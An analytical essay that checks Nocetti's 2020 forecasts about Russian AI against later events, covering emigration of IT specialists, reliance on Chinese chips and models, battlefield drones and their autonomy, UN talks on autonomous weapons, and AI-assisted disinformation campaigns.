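Nocetti's evidence on brain drain mixes the wish to emigrate, actual emigration and the decline in research employment. In a 2018 survey, 57% of Russians under 30 and 46% of the whole working-age population said they would like to work abroad, but most people who say this never move. He also reports that emigration accelerated after 2012 and peaked between 2014 and 2017. His most striking figure, that Russia "lost" more than 140,000 researchers between 2005 and 2016, is a fall in the number of people employed in research, so it also counts those who retired, died or took other jobs in Russia.

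Nocetti's simplest explanation for why people left is pay. A developer in Russia earned on average a quarter of an American salary, although lower living costs made up some of the difference. Few skilled immigrants came to replace those who left. In the defence industry, the average age of specialists was over 50, and only 4% of the workforce was under 30.

Nocetti also describes an "internal brain drain" to foreign companies operating in Russia. Microsoft helped to finance master's courses in AI at nine Russian universities, Samsung opened an AI centre in Moscow in 2018, and Huawei planned to hire more than 1,000 specialists for its centres in Moscow and St Petersburg. The authorities tolerated this, and one economic journalist told Nocetti that they preferred it to seeing young talent leave the country. It was a sensible compromise, but it depended on foreign companies wanting to stay.

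The invasion sharply sped up Russia's loss of IT specialists. Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 were abroad, around a tenth of the workforce of Russian IT companies. A minister has little reason to exaggerate such a number, and an independent study found a similar share. Johannes Wachs's *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023) followed highly active software developers who had listed a Russian location on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2021. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share may be higher. Those who left had been more active and more central to joint projects than those who stayed.

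This last finding matters most for AI, where a few people can make a large difference to a model. However, none of these figures covers AI specialists separately. Shadayev said that 80% of the specialists abroad still worked for Russian companies. That limited the damage at first, but someone who already lives in Belgrade or Yerevan can change employer without moving. Nebius, Yandex's former parent, started out after the split with several hundred engineers, many of them from Yandex.

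The state tried hard to keep its IT workers. From March 2022 it offered accredited IT companies a profit-tax holiday, and their employees cheap mortgages and deferment of military service. It also exempted many IT workers from the mobilisation of September 2022, which had prompted a second wave of Russians to leave. The digital ministry opposed politicians who wanted to punish those working from abroad. These measures probably persuaded some people to stay, but they did not bring about a general return. *The Bell*, an independent Russian business publication, counted at least 650,000 people from all professions who had left after the invasion and were still abroad in mid-2024. Reliable figures for IT workers who have come back are much scarcer.

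Nocetti was right that Russia would keep losing skilled people, and his forecast did not depend on a war. But he attributes the brain drain mainly to salaries and opportunities, along with a worsening political climate. After 2022, many people left because they opposed the war or feared being sent to fight in it, and incentives such as cheap mortgages do little to address either reason.

### China as supplier

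Nocetti's boldest forecast is that Russia will grow ever more dependent on China. He based it on Russia's lack of influence over technical standards, its lack of companies to rival the Chinese technology giants, and the weakness of its venture capital compared with Chinese funding.

Huawei is Nocetti's main example. The company had been in Russia since the 1990s and expanded there after the United States sanctioned it in May 2019. It bought facial recognition technology from the Russian firm Vocord for $50 million, opened a joint laboratory with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and agreed to start a cloud business with Sberbank. He calls the name of that business, SberCloud.Advanced, "something of a ruse" to keep Huawei clear of American sanctions. Huawei also lobbied to build Russia's 5G network.

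Russians had misgivings about working with China. An industry representative complained to Nocetti that Chinese companies, long accused of stealing military designs, were now taking civilian patents too. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences publicly called for a review of scientific cooperation with China. Others worried about where Russian data would end up and about Chinese employers absorbing Russian talent. Experts seemed to consider sharing military AI unacceptable. The head of the Safe Internet League, a pro-government group, complained instead that China hardly noticed Russia in AI, because Russia had little to offer and young Chinese entrepreneurs were looking to the West.

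Her view has held up well. After the invasion Huawei stopped taking new orders in Russia, and at the end of 2022 Russian newspapers reported that it was closing the division that sold to Russian businesses. Huawei had good reason to fear further American penalties, and Russia was a comparatively small market. Nocetti had expected sanctions on Russia and China to push Huawei and Russia together, but from 2022 they also gave Huawei a reason to limit its business there.

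Russia's dependence on China grew anyway, through less visible channels. American officials said in April 2024 that about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics had come from China in 2023. Many of these were ordinary components, and some were Western chips resold by Chinese traders. Russia can't count on China for the most advanced AI chips, however. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese ones, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. China's chipmakers also work under American controls and have many customers at home, so they may have few chips to spare.

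Software has been much easier to obtain. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and train further. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025, and T-Bank also built its own models on Qwen. Sber says it trains its largest models from scratch, but the design of GigaChat 3 Ultra closely follows that of China's DeepSeek V3. This dependence is milder than the need for chips, since China cannot take back models that Russian companies have already downloaded. But Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, and Russian developers would then have to do far more of the expensive early training themselves, for which they lack the hardware.

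Joint research is harder to judge. Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters in February 2025 that the bank planned projects with Chinese researchers, soon after DeepSeek had shown how much a Chinese laboratory could do with limited computing power. Such plans are modest evidence of cooperation, as were the agreements and joint technology parks that Nocetti listed in 2020. Russian suspicion of China is better documented. In June 2025 *The New York Times* published details of an internal document in which the FSB, Russia's security service, warned that Chinese intelligence was trying to recruit disaffected Russian scientists and obtain military technology. Nocetti's interviewees had told him something similar five years earlier.

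### Is the isolation still "only relative"?

Nocetti concludes that Russia's isolation is "only relative, so it retains some degree of sovereignty" in technology. He points to exchanges of expertise as well as the American and Chinese partnerships.

Russia's ties with Western and South Korean companies did not survive. In March 2022, Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia and Samsung suspended shipments. Microsoft's Russian subsidiary later moved to declare bankruptcy. Nvidia, which had helped build Sberbank's supercomputer, closed its Russian office in October 2022. Samsung is the least clear of the three cases because its decision concerned products more than research, but it was no longer the sort of partner Nocetti had in mind.

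Russia still has Chinese models and components, probably some smuggled Nvidia servers, and neighbours who trade with both sides. AsiaOne reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in November 2026 that Russian companies were welcome there and described Yandex as the country's biggest employer. Together with Putin's decree on foreign data centres, this could give Russian developers a legal way to rent computing power that they cannot import. They are unlikely to rent it from Freedom Holding's new cluster, though. The company's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia, and he would be risking his supply of American chips.

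Nocetti's description "only relative" is still accurate, but the conclusion he draws from it with the word "so" is weak. In 2020 Russia could play American and Chinese partners against each other, which gave it some room for manoeuvre. Its remaining connections run through a supplier that can refuse to sell, smugglers, and a neighbour whose own access to Nvidia depends on Washington. These connections keep Russian AI going, but they leave Russia with less sovereignty than it had when Nocetti wrote.

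## Military AI and information operations

Export controls have done less harm to Russia's drones than to its language models, because drones need few chips. This is one reason Russia has done better with AI at the front than in the data centre. Nocetti expected the armed forces to get a large share of Russian AI, but he looked for progress in state laboratories and costly weapons. Much of it has come from cheap drones, some of which volunteers first built in garages.

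### The defence ministry's programme

When Nocetti calls Russian AI "militarized", he mainly means that the defence ministry was organising it. By his account, the armed forces took up the term "artificial intelligence" in 2017, after the economic development ministry held a round table on the subject at the army's annual arms fair. In March 2018 the defence ministry ran an AI conference with the education ministry and the Academy of Sciences, and a ten-point plan followed. The plan included military items, such as AI war games, as well as items that would have suited any ministry, such as training more experts. The civilian strategy, which does not mention defence, came a year and a half later.

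The Foundation for Advanced Research was one of two central institutions. The government set it up in October 2012 as Russia's answer to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. It had 46 laboratories and worked on image recognition, big data and, from 2015, mostly military robots. Its budget was about $60 million a year, 2% of DARPA's. Sergei Shoigu, whom Nocetti credits with the foundation, became defence minister only in November 2012, a month after it began.

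The other institution was ERA, a research campus that opened in June 2018 at Anapa, on the Black Sea. Nocetti counted almost 600 researchers and 12 companies there. Eighty research bureaus had announced plans to join, which would have brought the number of researchers to 2,000. He had doubts about ERA's prospects, partly because Skolkovo, the civilian technology park, had done poorly at bringing state and private researchers together.

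The easiest promise to check is a plan, backed by the defence ministry in September 2015, to automate 30% of its military platforms by 2025. But Nocetti warns that people in Russia and elsewhere often confuse AI with automation. He defines AI as a system's ability to work out the best way to reach its objectives, and automation as its freedom to pursue them, which engineers would more often call autonomy. Software that sorts satellite photographs may be good AI without controlling anything. A remote-controlled robot is unmanned but may contain no AI, so the ministry could have met its 30% target with very little AI.

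### The showpieces at war

Nocetti does not always heed his own warning that Russian officials show off unproven systems. He describes the T-14 Armata tank as "in reality, a crew-less, remotely operated platform", but only its turret is unmanned, and a crew of three sits in an armoured capsule in the hull. The tank has hardly been used in the war in Ukraine. Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state arms conglomerate Rostec, said in March 2024 that it was too expensive to send there and that the army would rather buy the T-90, an older design.

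The Su-57 fighter, another of his examples, has flown in the war, mostly firing missiles from long range. In October 2024 a Russian jet, probably a Su-57, shot down a Russian S-70 over eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a large stealth drone designed to fly alongside the Su-57, and the most likely explanation is that the drone's operators had lost control of it.

Ground robots did no better, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026). In 2016 Russia unveiled the Uran-9, which carries a cannon, anti-tank missiles and flamethrowers. During trials in Syria, operators could control it in towns from no more than 300 to 500 metres away, and they lost contact with it for periods ranging from a minute to an hour and a half. Russian specialists concluded that such robots would not be ready for combat for another 10 to 15 years. The Uran-9 and two similar projects have since disappeared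 from public view.

Kronshtadt, a private company that depends on state contracts, is a good example of a developer promising more than it delivers. In 2021 it presented plans for a large drone, Grom, that would command up to ten small ones. Three years later it had shown only a revised airframe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms had reached the front. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

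### What became of the 30% target and ERA

Nobody seems to have published a figure showing whether the army met its 30% target, and the answer depends on what counts as a platform. Russia now uses so many small drones that its unmanned aircraft far outnumber its crewed ones, so the target looks low if those drones count. But the 2015 plan gave priority to driverless vehicles, and if the target applied to those, Russia almost certainly missed it.

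The Kyiv think tank StateWatch counted 32 models of Russian ground robot in April 2026, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. The range is wide, but the fleet is probably not large. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, spoke of several hundred ground robots reaching the army in 2024, while Russia has thousands of tanks and other armoured vehicles. Ukrainska Pravda cites a tally, based on photographs and videos, of at least 69 ground robots lost by Russia and 247 by Ukraine. A Russian military document that the newspaper obtained gives an average of 3 kilometres per robot per week, which suggests that Russia's losses are low because it uses its robots little, rather than because it uses them carefully.

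The main obstacle is communication. Most Russian units lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026 and went back to radio control, which hills and Ukrainian jamming can block. Moscow has not scaled back its goals, though. A Ukrainian intelligence official quoted by Espreso said it wants unmanned systems to make up as much as 40% of the systems on the battlefield.

ERA still exists, at least as a channel for state money to AI companies, but it is harder to find a weapon it produced. CSIS examines four Russian drone programmes in detail and does not credit ERA with any of them.

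### What AI does in Russian drones

The Russian army wants AI mostly to cope with jamming. Both sides transmit radio noise that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot and blocks satellite navigation. Software on board can then take over part of the pilot's work. It can recognise targets such as vehicles or people in the camera image, steer the drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot has chosen a target (terminal guidance), and navigate without satellites, typically by comparing the ground below with stored data.

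This software can be crude. The Molniya, a small aircraft of foam and plywood, has a guidance system that follows a moving patch of contrast in the image. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, but the pilot has already chosen the target. CSIS puts the drone's original price at about $300, rising to $5,000 for a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link. The better-known Lancet, an attack drone, costs about $50,000. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with some 400 Lancets.

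The broadest recent survey is Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, from October 2026. It covers 106 companies and institutions, of which 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapons. Another 13 work on computer vision for surveillance, and Kontur reports that the security agencies use facial recognition to track men of conscription age.

Kontur is a Ukrainian think tank that argues for wider sanctions on these companies. Its figures on existing sanctions are inconsistent. A chart shows Ukraine sanctioning 50 of the companies, the United States 42, the EU 31 and Britain 9, but the text gives 58, 44, 33 and 10. The findings on weapons do not depend on these numbers, and two of them go against Kontur's interest in making the industry look dangerous. Kontur knows of no fully autonomous Russian drone and no practical use of drone swarms, although units of Rostec are working on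 them.

CSIS disagrees about one drone, the V2U, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Its main evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists who took captured drones apart. Those from June and July 2025 had a mobile-phone modem through which an operator could reach them. Those from October and November had no modem, so nobody could steer them or call them off, but they had an Nvidia computing module and software that could search for targets.

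CSIS's most alarming example is less convincing. It reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route when they came across vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. The first V2Us known to lack modems appeared months later, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings and fly as a kind of swarm, but says it cannot confirm this.

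Much of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. The later V2U probably qualifies if the term means that software picks the target and nobody can intervene after launch. A stricter definition would require the software to reliably tell a military target from a bus, and there is no good evidence that Russia has a drone that can do this. Kontur lists the V2U among drones with elements of autonomy, which is safe but perhaps too mild for a weapon its operators cannot recall.

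### State laboratories or garages?

Nocetti expected military AI to come from the ministry and its partners in the arms industry, a common view before the full-scale invasion. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) also described a field led by state-owned companies, and reported worries in Russia that heavy federal funding discouraged risk-taking.

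During the war, development has often begun with civilians rather than the state. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya drone in informal workshops, and it had reached the front by May 2024, before the government paid for mass production. Volunteers in Ulan-Ude, in eastern Siberia, created the Kurier, one of Russia's most common ground robots, and later handed production to a company. An entrepreneur founded Project Archangel, a network of drone schools, in 2022. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up its own centre, Rubicon, partly on that model, and absorbed experienced volunteer units into it. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said that he is fully satisfied with "garage-level" development.

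ZALA Aero, the Kalashnikov group company that makes the Lancet attack drone, also sells drones to civilian customers and may have adapted its civilian software for the Lancet. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach. CSIS linked the name to IRRA, software that ZALA advertises for inspecting energy facilities and spotting fires. The link rests on little more than the name, but the same computer vision skills would serve both purposes.

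The state remains important, partly because it can build forces on a scale that no volunteer group could. Rostec's companies make infrared cameras and radar sensors for drones, and Kontur counts 12 universities and research institutes working on military AI. Russia now builds its long-range Geran drones, which began as the Iranian Shahed, in large numbers at Alabuga, a state-backed industrial zone. In autumn 2025 Putin created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the branch to have about 190 battalions, most of them flying drones.

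Nocetti was therefore wrong about where many of the ideas would come from but largely right about the state's power to direct them. His broader point, that the Kremlin values flexibility more than a competitive industry, fits the Molniya better than it fits any of the weapons he names. Russia's gains are also narrow. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry*, finds that the arms industry is in "innovation stagnation", relies on Soviet designs and struggles to build anything truly new. He still expects it to produce systems that are "good enough" to threaten Ukraine and NATO. Cheap drones with simple AI suit such an industry well.

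### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Nocetti writes that Russia strongly opposes any treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, and that in autumn 2018 it and the United States blocked progress towards a ban. He links this to a "lack of scruples" about using such weapons, but offers little evidence for that motive.

Russia gave other reasons in a statement to the UN talks in July 2022. It accepted that people must not lose meaningful control over these weapons and that the operator is responsible for their use, but argued that states could not easily define such control without politicising the question. It also said that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than soldiers, which would spare civilians, and do not act from panic or revenge. It is hard to believe that a government then bombing Ukrainian cities was concerned for civilians, although American diplomats have also argued that such technology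 could reduce civilian deaths.

Russian officers and experts had more scruples than Nocetti implies, at least on paper. Edmonds and colleagues found that many thought an operator should stay in the decision cycle, for both ethical and military reasons. Others thought total autonomy was inevitable, partly because of what they believed the Americans intended.

Russia's position on autonomous weapons has not softened. In November 2025, Russia and the United States were among five states that voted against a resolution on these weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, while 156 supported it. A year later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as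 countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how they gave way over the last night of the conference. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. At about two in the morning Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three neither was in the text, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal force. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives a similar outline. It reports that Russia, the United States, Israel and some others considered the demands premature and excessive, and that the conference put the question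 off until 2028.

Nocetti described the policy accurately. It can be explained by Russia's reluctance to restrict a kind of weapon that it is developing, and may already be using, in a war it wants to win. A lack of scruples may make that policy easier to choose, but the United States and Israel also want to keep such weapons as an option.

### Disinformation with borrowed tools

Nocetti thought the skill of earlier Russian information operations lay more in opportunism than in technology. The operators used ordinary social networks and exploited the way these sold targeted advertising. He expected AI to make fake text, sound and video cheaper to produce, to help propagandists play on emotions, and to let them aim fakes at particular groups. His account of targeting is muddled, because the distribution networks he describes in a footnote are servers that make web pages load faster and don't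 choose who sees them. He forecast that Russia would probably not drive these changes but would adapt to them.

That is roughly what happened. In June 2025 the research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech reported that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitates real news organisations, had made pictures with Flux, a German company's image generator. They counted 587 pieces of content in about eight months, compared with 230 in an earlier one-year period. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of more than 300 fake websites, was writing articles with altered versions of Llama 3, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Because CopyCop ran its own copy, no foreign supplier could close its account.

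OpenAI did close accounts belonging to another Russian operation, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). OpenAI said the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Soviet intelligence also used front organisations and forgeries; the new element, ChatGPT, came from an American company.

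It is much harder to show that such campaigns change minds. The best evidence comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Russian-linked propaganda site. After the site adopted AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment did not test whether the site could attract readers.

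Some Russian sites may be trying to reach readers through chatbots instead. The Pravda network republishes Kremlin claims in huge quantities but has few visitors. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in 33% of their answers. A few months later, Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of only 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). The tests used different questions, and NewsGuard based its own on false stories that the network was already spreading. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots mostly picked up such claims where reliable sources were scarce, a weakness that propagandists can exploit but did not create.

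The operation in Latin America got further than most, because some of its claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. OpenAI can see what the operators typed into ChatGPT, but it can't see as directly what the public believed.
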